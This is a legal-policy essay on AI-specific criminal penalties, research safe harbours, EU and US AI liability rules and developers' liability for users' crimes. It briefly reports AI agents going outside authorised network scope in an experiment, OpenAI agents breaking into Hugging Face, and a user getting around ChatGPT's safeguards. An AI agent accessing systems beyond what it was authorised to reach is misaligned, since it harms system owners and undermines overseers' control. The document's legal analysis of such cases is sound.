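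### How the penalty reaches them

Vague legal wording matters most for conduct near the edge of an existing offence. A marketer, for example, may not know exactly where enthusiastic selling becomes fraud. An extra penalty for using AI doesn't move that line, but it increases the penalty for misjudging it. The marketer can avoid the increase by giving up AI instead of toning down the claim, and the public would then see the same dubious advertisement.

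A special penalty could also make the tool look suspicious. In *State v. Levie* (2005), a child exploitation case, a Minnesota appeals court held that an encryption program on the defendant's computer was at least somewhat relevant to the case against him, although a witness had acknowledged that such software might come with every new Macintosh. The case didn't involve a special penalty for encryption, but a statute linking AI to crime would presumably make it easier to draw the same inference from a voice-cloning program.

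At work, a compliance department often decides whether staff may use AI. Dickinson cites an article explaining that compliance officers who fear personal liability err on the side of caution, even when that is costly for the firm. But employers also ban AI for other reasons, so counting workplace bans would be a poor way to measure the effect of criminal penalties. Samsung, for example, restricted its staff's use of generative AI in 2023 after engineers had put confidential code into ChatGPT.

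The harshest results are likely in regulated trades, where some offences don't require a guilty mind. Under US food law, a manager who used AI to schedule cleaning could commit a misdemeanour if the software missed a machine and food was contaminated, even if the manager didn't know about the contamination. The sentencing guideline for such offences starts at level 6, or 0–6 months for a first offender. Two extra levels for AI wouldn't change that range, but a minimum level of 12, like the one for sophisticated means, would raise it to 10–12 months, given the one-year maximum for a first offence. A manager who had relied on a faulty paper checklist would get no increase, which gives managers a reason to choose paper even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

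Courts have punished careless professionals without any AI-specific rule. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. The judge used the ordinary rule on court filings, which would also have applied if a junior colleague had made the cases up.

### Does punishing misuse build trust?

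Supporters of a special penalty can argue the opposite, that people will adopt AI faster if they see the law punish those who abuse it. A pensioner who believes that voice-clone fraudsters go to prison might be more willing to talk to a bank's AI assistant.

A harsher penalty for AI-enabled crime would encourage lawful use of AI only if it made people believe the risk was lower and that belief changed what they did. Both steps are doubtful. Few people would notice an increase of two sentencing guideline levels, and a well-publicised penalty might remind them of the danger instead of reassuring them. Protecting people against loss seems a more direct way to build trust. US law, for example, caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50, whether or not the police catch the thief.

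No published study seems to have measured whether the AI-specific penalties in Italy and Peru discourage lawful use of AI or encourage it by reassuring users. AI use was already spreading quickly before either law existed, so early users evidently didn't need that reassurance.

Some evidence supports the general idea of a chilling effect. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* describes a study of Wikipedia use which found that the threat of surveillance by the US National Security Agency had deterred tens of millions of people, perhaps more, from searching freely for information. The effect of an AI sentence enhancement should be much smaller, because it threatens only people who might be convicted of a crime, while surveillance can affect anyone who goes online. The study's method is still useful because it measures people's behavior instead of relying on what they say about their fears.

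Surveying firms would be a cheaper way to start measuring whether criminal laws deter lawful use of AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has asked businesses that considered AI and decided against it whether unclear legal consequences were a reason. That question doesn't separate criminal penalties from liability for damage. Asking about criminal penalties separately, before and after a new law, would begin to show whether the law deterred firms.

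### Security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The best-documented precedent is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking statute of 1986. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In 1996 Congress extended it to effectively any computer connected to the internet. According to Dickinson, once every office worker had such a computer, an employee who checked personal email against company policy had arguably broken a federal criminal law. Private parties could also sue under the Act.

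Prosecutors used this reading against Lori Drew, whom they accused of bullying a 13-year-old neighbour through a fake MySpace account. The girl had died by suicide. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanours under the Act, on the theory that she had broken the site's terms of service, but the judge overturned the convictions in 2009. In 2008, Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students who planned to present a flaw in its fare cards at a hacker conference. One judge ordered them not to give the talk. Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order, but the conference was already over.

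Researchers best remember the prosecution of Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who downloaded a large number of academic articles from the digital library JSTOR through MIT's network. Announcing the charges in 2011, Carmen Ortiz, the chief federal prosecutor in Boston, put the case in technology-neutral terms, saying "stealing is stealing, whether you use a computer command or a crowbar." Her office said he faced up to 35 years in prison. A later indictment had 11 counts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and two of wire fraud. Swartz died by suicide in January 2013, before trial.

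In *Statement of United States Attorney Carmen M. Ortiz*, Ortiz later said that Aaron Swartz's conduct hadn't warranted the severe punishments Congress had authorised, and that her office would have recommended a six-month sentence. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, thought that any good federal prosecutor would have brought much the same charges. Even if both are right, the case would still frighten people, because someone deciding whether to start a project sees a possible 35-year sentence and can't know that prosecutors would recommend six months.

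Security researchers took the Swartz case as a warning, although he had not been testing security. SC Media's *Fear of prosecution hampers security research* reported that researchers were cutting back or scrapping projects for fear of being prosecuted as he was. Green, a cryptography expert, described one project whose researchers had stopped work because they might be prosecuted.

### How many researchers gave up?

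Nobody has a reliable count of research projects abandoned because of legal risk. In 2016, 75% of experts polled by The Christian Science Monitor's *Influencers* said that the Act restricted necessary research too much, but this measures opinion about the law. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, interviewed researchers about their own choices. Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is* reported that nearly half saw a significant legal risk in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks. According to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, the study had only 20 interviewees, and the first few suggested the rest.

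Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who cover the field. About half had received a legal threat, and 63% of that group did not retract or change their work. Across the whole sample, 44% said that fear of threats had affected what they did. The survey also asked about threats from criminals, and some respondents had avoided writing about particular gangs, so the 44% figure doesn't isolate the chilling effect of law. The respondents volunteered, so people with experiences to report were probably over-represented.

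The most detailed account is *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), which draws on interviews with 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, and with eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. A summary, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), describes people who abandoned projects, avoided whole subjects or kept quiet about security flaws they had found, a practice called "stockpiling". *Above the Parapets*, a post on an advocacy blog, adds that three had been offered "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence. All 36 researchers took part because they had experience of legal risk, so the study shows how that risk deters research but not how often it does.

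It also complicates the case against technology-specific law, because neutral wording doesn't protect lawful users if the rule is too broad. Researchers mentioned contract law most often as a legal risk, because tests often break a website's terms of service. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act came second and the copyright statute third, followed by defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Contract, defamation and fraud law are technology-neutral. A researcher who creates fake accounts to see which advertisements a site shows to different people is using false information, and may worry about fraud law even though nobody loses any money. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) makes a similar point about research on government services and political disinformation, where officials may have a motive to use criminal law against the researchers.

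### Van Buren and the 2022 policy

The Supreme Court narrowed the anti-hacking statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), 35 years after Congress passed it. A police officer had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons in a database that he was allowed to use only for work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their authorised access only when they obtain information that is off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. It said the government's reading would make criminals of millions of otherwise law-abiding people.

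In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make things safer. The policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner.

The Department of Justice's policy, set out in *9-48.000*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court, and a later administration could withdraw it. Under the policy, researchers lose their authorisation if a system's owner clearly revokes it, for example with a cease-and-desist letter. Prosecutors may also treat a "novel or sophisticated technique" as a reason why a case needs more deterrence, which could count against a tester who uses an AI agent and whose good faith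 is disputed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that the policy did nothing about civil lawsuits or state anti-hacking laws, some of which are broader than the federal one.

### Safe harbours for testing AI

The policy covers research into security flaws. Someone who tests whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants or gives dangerous medical advice may not be looking for a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, made this point in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, had asked the Justice Department for guidance on AI and hadn't received it.

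AI companies can also block researchers' access without going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that companies were implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who exposed safety problems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked companies to promise that they wouldn't take legal action against good-faith research or close the researchers' accounts. It added that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith.

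HackerOne (2026) turned part of this into a standard that companies can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. It matters legally because access with the owner's permission is not unauthorised access. But a company can't waive a sentence enhancement or authorise access to anyone else's computer.

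That limit matters more now that testers use AI agents. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people with an agent were far more likely to go outside the part of the network they were allowed to attack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional access, which protects a tester whose agent does this unexpectedly. A tester who has seen it happen before has a weaker claim that the access was unintentional, and a broad AI penalty would increase the punishment they risk in any prosecution.

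AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws that defenders find. *Above the Parapets*, by Park and Thomas, reports that Anthropic found 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and that the projects had fixed 97 of them at the time of writing.

With a backlog like that, deterring one researcher may harm the public less than it did in 2013. But anti-hacking laws are rarely a problem for people who study open-source code on their own machines. They are a greater risk for people who look for flaws in a hospital's website or a bank's servers, which usually requires accessing someone else's computer. AI doesn't remove that legal risk, and criminals who search the same systems with the same tools ignore it.

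### Penalties for encrypting a crime

Encryption is the closest precedent for punishing the use of a general-purpose tool. In 1997 Congressman Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act. The bill would mainly have relaxed export controls on encryption, but it would also have created an offence of using encryption to further or conceal a federal crime, with up to five years in prison for a first conviction and ten for a later one. Civil-liberties groups that liked the rest of the bill objected to this offence because they expected encryption to become routine in communication. The offence would then apply to almost any crime, they argued, and make a privacy tool look criminal. Congress passed neither the bill nor a similar provision that the Justice Department drafted in 2003.

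Under *Encryption used in criminal activity*, a section of the Code of Virginia passed in 1999, anyone who "willfully uses encryption to further any criminal activity" commits a separate misdemeanour, which carries up to 12 months in jail. The section was still in force in January 2026. It applies even if the encryption didn't make the crime worse or harder to solve.

The objectors correctly predicted how common encryption would become. Phones, websites and messaging apps now encrypt by default, so a person who sends a threat over WhatsApp arguably commits two offences in Virginia. A defence lawyer could argue that people who never think about encryption don't use it "willfully". Nobody seems to have published figures on how often prosecutors have charged the encryption offence, so it is hard to tell whether they ignore it or use it as an extra charge in plea negotiations.

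Encryption became universal even though one state made its criminal use a misdemeanour, but this is weak evidence that such laws needn't stop lawful use. Companies switched encryption on for their customers, so most people never had to decide whether to adopt it, and few would have heard of the law. AI that comes with a phone will probably spread in the same way. Such laws could more easily deter a small business from using an AI agent that it has to choose, pay for and supervise.

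### A firm, a tester and an ordinary user

The table compares a neutral rule with a penalty that applies to any use of AI in a crime.

| Lawful user | Neutral rule | Penalty for any use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A small firm that writes advertisements and answers customers with AI | Answers for false statements however it produced them | The same, with a heavier sentence if a mistake amounts to an offence; the firm may pay for legal advice or give up the tool |
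| A security tester who uses an AI agent | Still at risk if the access or fraud law is broad | More exposure if the agent strays; more pressure to plead guilty |
| An ordinary user who drafts letters with a chatbot | Little to fear | Little direct risk, but some chance of suspicion in an unrelated investigation |

Small firms probably have the most to lose from an AI-specific penalty, since they can't spread the cost of legal advice over thousands of employees. They may also have little recourse against their AI providers, whose terms can shift legal risks and costs and eliminate whole categories of lawsuit, as Newman and Sawicki (2026) point out in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*. Owners of these firms have even more reason to be cautious about a criminal penalty than a civil one, because a contract can't transfer a prison sentence to the provider.

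For a security tester, the breadth of the underlying offence matters more than whether the law mentions AI. A legislature that rejected every AI penalty but kept a vague anti-hacking law would leave the tester facing most of the same legal risk. Britain has recognised this problem and committed in late 2025 to revising its Computer Misuse Act.

### Protections to write into the statute

Four provisions would remove most of the risk to lawful users:

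1. *An intent requirement.* The defendant must have intended the underlying crime and known about the use of AI that triggers the penalty. Virginia's law on computer trespass is a partial model. The Code of Virginia's *Computer trespass; penalty* requires "malicious intent" or "intentionally deceptive means" without authority. The first phrase protects researchers better, because a tester with a fake account is being deceptive on purpose.
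2. *A predicate crime.* The penalty should apply only after a conviction for a listed offence that itself requires intent, such as fraud or extortion. That would exclude the food manager. Virginia's "any criminal activity" is too loose, since it includes minor offences and honest mistakes.
3. *A research exemption.* It should be in the statute, where a defendant can rely on it, and should protect against civil claims as well as prosecution. It should cover tests for bias and dangerous behaviour as well as security flaws, and a court should decide what counts as good faith, not the company under test. The Justice Department's exclusion of extortion belongs here too.
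4. *A narrow trigger.* The text should name the dangerous use, such as imitating a real person to deceive a victim, so that a firm knows which tools it can use without a lawyer.

The first two measures add very little to prosecutors' work, because serious fraud cases already require proof of intent. The exemption for researchers is harder to write, since some offenders will claim to be researchers. The law could reasonably require a tester to produce some evidence of good faith, such as notes made at the time or a prompt report to the system's owner, before the prosecution has to disprove it.

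## Special rules for AI in tort law

Tort law presents the same choice as sentencing. A legislature can give people harmed through AI a stronger claim than people harmed in other ways, or apply the ordinary rules to everyone. But the arguments differ because compensation depends mainly on what the victim lost. Someone with a broken hip needs the same operation whether the injury resulted from a nurse's mistake or a chatbot's. A special rule is therefore easiest to defend if AI makes it harder for victims to win cases they ought to win.

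### A mistake about medicine

Suppose a clinic rents an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. A patient with epilepsy asks how to come off a drug, and the assistant gives her a schedule that is much too fast. She has a seizure, falls and breaks her hip. Treatment and lost wages cost her $60,000. To win a negligence claim against the clinic, she has to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her injury, and that the law compensates for that kind of damage.

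The clinic clearly owes its patients a duty of care. Duty would be harder to prove if the assistant had given bad investment advice, because courts restrict claims for carelessness that costs people money without injuring them or damaging their property.

Carelessness depends on what a reasonable clinic would have done. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a pharmacist could check each answer an AI assistant gives about stopping a drug for $4, and one unchecked answer in 10,000 leads to a $60,000 injury. The expected loss is $6 per answer, so the clinic should have paid for the check. If only one unchecked answer in 30,000 leads to such an injury, the expected loss is $2, so the clinic was not careless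 in skipping the check and the patient receives no compensation.

If the clinic was careless, the patient must still prove two things to establish causation. The first is that a check would have stopped the schedule from reaching her, which is easy because a pharmacist would have noticed the error. The second is that the schedule caused the seizure, which is harder because people with epilepsy can have seizures anyway, but it would be just as hard if a doctor had written the schedule. Nobody has to explain how the model produced the schedule unless she sues the developer for careless training. She would then have to trace one bad answer back to a decision about data or testing.

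Every tort system recognises a broken hip as damage. American courts would add punitive damages only for something much worse than an ordinary mistake, such as ignoring a series of complaints about dangerous schedules. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards will be constitutional if punitive damages are ten or more times the compensation. For this patient, punitive damages would therefore rarely reach $600,000. Most European countries do not award them.

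### Replacing an employee with software

AI makes one weakness of the neutral route much more important. If a nurse carelessly writes a dangerous schedule, the clinic has to pay even if it trained and supervised the nurse perfectly, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work. If the AI assistant writes the same schedule without any human involvement, there is no careless employee, so the patient has to prove that the clinic itself was careless. The patient still has to prove this under laws that stop defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

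A clinic can therefore reduce its liability by replacing a nurse with software, even if the software makes the same mistakes at the same rate. This is the best reason to change the law for everyday AI accidents, but the change need not favour people harmed by AI over other victims. A legislature could make a business liable for an automated system's act whenever it would have been liable for the same act by an employee. The patient would then win if a careful nurse would not have given her the schedule. Courts would still have to decide what standard to apply to tasks that no human employee could do, such as watching a million bank accounts at once.

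### What a special rule could change

*Strict liability* removes the need to prove carelessness. The law already imposes it for uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when those involved are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil would extend it to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, which he compares with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

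The analogy fits building a frontier model much better than using one. Only a few companies build frontier models, but more than a billion people use AI, and an activity that common is hard to call abnormal. Strict liability also does less to encourage precautions than it may seem to. If the clinic has to pay for every injury but a $4 check prevents only $2 of expected harm, it will still skip the check and pay the occasional claim. The loss then falls on the clinic instead of the patient. The clinic might also use the assistant less, which is good if a safer alternative exists and bad if patients would otherwise get no advice.

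*A presumption* does not change the legal test but shifts the burden of proof. A court might presume that a developer that refuses to hand over its test results was careless, or that the carelessness caused the bad answer. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise. This suits cases in which only the developer has the evidence.

*Statutory damages* are a fixed sum that victims can claim without proving how much they lost. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 allows $500 for an unlawful call that uses "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and up to three times as much if the caller broke the law knowingly. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that the phrase covers AI-cloned voices. If the voice-cloning caller also rang 3,000 people who hung up, they could in theory claim $1.5 million together. Fixed sums also suit sexual deepfakes, because humiliation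 has no market price. But neither case requires a rule about AI, since the 1991 wording already covers voice cloning and a fixed sum could apply to forged images however the forger made them.

*Higher punitive damages* for wrongs committed with AI would add little in a case like the caller's. Fraud is intentional, so the 12 victims can already ask for punitive damages. Their main difficulty is finding the caller and the money, and a larger judgment wouldn't help them if the caller has hidden or spent the $1.8 million.

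### Europe's withdrawn directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that relied on presumptions. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that the proposal aimed to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. The proposal was therefore worded specifically for AI but had a technology-neutral purpose.

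Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. If a claimant proved the defendant's fault and showed that the AI's output caused the damage, the court would also have presumed that the fault influenced the output, provided this was reasonably likely. The defendant could have rebutted either presumption.

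The European Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. A September 2024 study for the Parliament recommended that it cover general-purpose AI, but also recommended replacing it with a regulation on software in general. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris, although the proposal's prospects had not looked good before that. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025.

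Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports. A directive does let national rules differ somewhat, but withdrawing this one leaves 27 national laws on fault without even the shared presumptions it would have introduced. Her argument better supports a regulation, which would apply directly in every country.

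### Software as a product

The EU did adopt the other half of its plan, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and expressly counts software as a product, so apps, cloud services and AI systems now come under the same rules as physical goods. The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims, partly because the directive covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that people can claim for the loss of private data, and that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide a security update while it still controls the software. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a business.

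The directive also helps claimants with proof. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in a form people can understand. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. Difficulty of proof is a better trigger for this presumption than the use of AI, because it covers people harmed by a complicated medical implant as well as by an opaque model, and excludes those whose case against a chatbot is simple.

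Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, so older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial update may count as a new product. Many countries will be late. When Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reviewed progress with less than four months to go, the position was as follows:

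| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

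Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry published a draft that month, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament on 4 December. The delay matters to victims because an individual can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria acts, its courts can only interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

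The national laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower threshold for the presumptions than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive. Finland will also keep denying manufacturers the development-risk defence, which protects them if nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product. Elsewhere, developers may try that defence when a model behaves unexpectedly. It should be weak in the patient's case, because chatbots were already well known for giving confident wrong answers.

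### One claim under three rules

Suppose the patient sues the assistant's developer, which tested the assistant as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect. The table shows what she would have to prove under ordinary negligence law, the withdrawn directive and the new product rules.

| | Ordinary negligence | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
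| Was the developer careless? | She must prove it | She must prove it, unless the developer withholds evidence about a high-risk system | Irrelevant, but she must prove a defect |
| Did the carelessness or defect produce the bad schedule? | She must prove it | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely | She must prove it, but the court may presume the causal link |
| Did the schedule cause the seizure? | She must prove it | She must prove it | She must prove it, but the court may presume the causal link |
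| Result | She loses | She loses | She wins if the assistant was defective |

The presumption of causation in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would not have helped the claimant, because it would have applied only after she had proved fault. It would have helped her if the developer had been careless, for example by skipping a safety test, and nobody could tell whether the test would have caught this mistake.

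Even under the new directive, the developer has a good argument that a tapering schedule is only information. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, a reader was injured after following a health column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. The EU's highest court held that wrong advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product, and the new directive keeps the principle that information is not a product. The patient could reply that the assistant is more like a glucose monitor, which also supplies information but is plainly defective if its readings are wrong. The glucose monitor seems the closer comparison, because the assistant calculated a schedule for her in particular, but courts will have to settle the question.

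The patient could also sue the clinic, but the clinic would not count as the manufacturer merely because it used the software. Januschewsky takes the same view of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The clinic could count as the manufacturer if it sold the assistant under its own name. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still allows national claims based on contract or fault, so the patient could try to prove that the clinic was careless.

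The result also depends on the type of loss. If the assistant had been a financial agent that lost her $60,000, the product directive would give her nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises this limit and contrasts it with JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with the losses that its AI agent causes. The withdrawn directive could have helped in such a case if national law compensated for lost money.

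That gap is partly why the argument in Brussels has restarted. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens asked for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, was enough.

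Neither argument addresses the gaps in the law. The new product directive already applies much the same rules to AI as to a phone charger, while the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and does not compensate anyone. The clearer gap concerns accidents during testing. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in summer 2026. Hugging Face could not claim under the product directive, because only individuals can, and the directive does not cover data used for business. Van Sparrentak's proposal would cover testing and development, so it is more useful than her comparison suggests.

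### American chatbot cases

American courts have begun to apply ordinary tort law to chatbots without a new statute. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its role-playing chatbots heavily, died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that its app was not a product and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

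The decision distinguished product from information much as the horseradish case did, and it left room for a claim about the product. It was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, so it does not bind other courts. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

Causation is the main dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT's design contributed to their son's suicide, and claim negligence, defective design and inadequate warnings. OpenAI answered that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act that breaks the chain of causation, except in some cases, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. Whether a company owes such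 a duty to a teenager who confides in its chatbot is a new question, but a court can answer it with existing concepts.

More families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

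Other claims concern medical advice and are much more like the hypothetical patient's. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. They say it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. A person who did that could be liable under old law, so even here the parents are asking the court to treat the chatbot like a human adviser.

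These cases weaken the argument that victims can't sue without an AI statute. But they also show that when the law is left to the courts, each family has to argue again about whether a chatbot is a product, and a settlement leaves the next family with no appellate precedent.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such, and it would create a federal claim against developers on grounds including defective design and inadequate warnings. Although the bill is specific to AI, it mostly applies ordinary product liability. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

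Members of Congress have since proposed narrower and broader alternatives. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would remove some of the obstacles third parties face when they sue the developer of an AI system (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It could help those who never used the product, such as a pedestrian or a hacked business. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability when their AI agents hack someone (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A hearing the day before had put Hawley at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

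A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so a broadly worded override could take more claims away from victims than the new duty gives them.

### Harm too large to pay for

Most of these proposals concern injuries that a developer could afford to compensate. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts with harms too large for any developer to compensate. If an AI system kills millions of people, its developer will be bankrupt or there may be no court left to hear the claim. The developer therefore has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond what it could pay.

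Weil proposes collecting some of that money early, through punitive damages in "near miss" cases, which are accidents small enough to compensate but related to the larger danger. Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer could pay at most $10 billion. The $990 billion it could not pay has an expected cost of 0.001 × $990 billion, or $990 million. If the release also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $50 million near miss, punitive damages of $9.9 billion in that case would make the developer face that full expected cost in advance.

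Existing law would not allow this. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two obstacles: the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages. In the example, the $9.9 billion in punitive damages is 198 times the compensation, and under *State Farm* even ten times is hard to defend. Courts may give some weight to harm that could have happened, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never occurred. A tenfold change in either probability in the example would change the award tenfold.

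Weil acknowledges other limits in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. If one lab's progress pushes its rivals to take more risks, the law can't reasonably make the first lab pay for what the others do. Some disasters may also come without an earlier near miss. Developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making the large ones less likely. Punitive damages would therefore have to depend on whether precautions against the small accident would also reduce the larger risk.

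Compulsory insurance would avoid some of these problems, because a developer would pay the premium even if nothing went wrong. Weil's framework, as the Berkman Klein Center summarises it, includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that takes too few precautions. But no insurer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster either, so the premium would reflect only the part of the risk below the policy's limit.

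Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that frontier developers impose risks on other people. Liability has an advantage when a developer knows better than any regulator which precautions work. But for disasters that would bankrupt the developer, that advantage depends on near misses happening first and on courts allowing punitive damages far above the usual limits. A regulator can require a precaution before either happens.

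## Liability of developers for users' crimes

A victim of AI-enabled crime often has little to gain from suing the offender, who may be dead, abroad or penniless. The company that built the model is easier to find and can usually pay. Most chatbot tort cases concern harm to the user. Secondary liability, or responsibility for a wrong someone else committed, is harder to justify because the user chose to hurt a third person and the developer may not have known.

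### Helping someone else commit a crime

The ordinary American law on helping criminals is technology-neutral. Anyone who aids and abets a federal crime can be punished as if they had committed it, and victims can sometimes sue the helper. But the helper must have meant to help, and since 2023 the Supreme Court has made that hard to prove against companies that sell to the general public.

On 1 January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. A victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, but unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong.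 Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one requires strong evidence of the other. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family could not point to any duty to cut off customers who misused the service.

Mexico's government made a similar claim against seven American gun manufacturers, arguing that they kept supplying dealers they knew were illegally selling guns to traffickers, who delivered them to Mexican drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court unanimously rejected this claim too, partly because the complaint named no such dealers and gave no good reason to think the manufacturers knew who they were. A merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods, and failing to prevent misuse rarely counts as helping.

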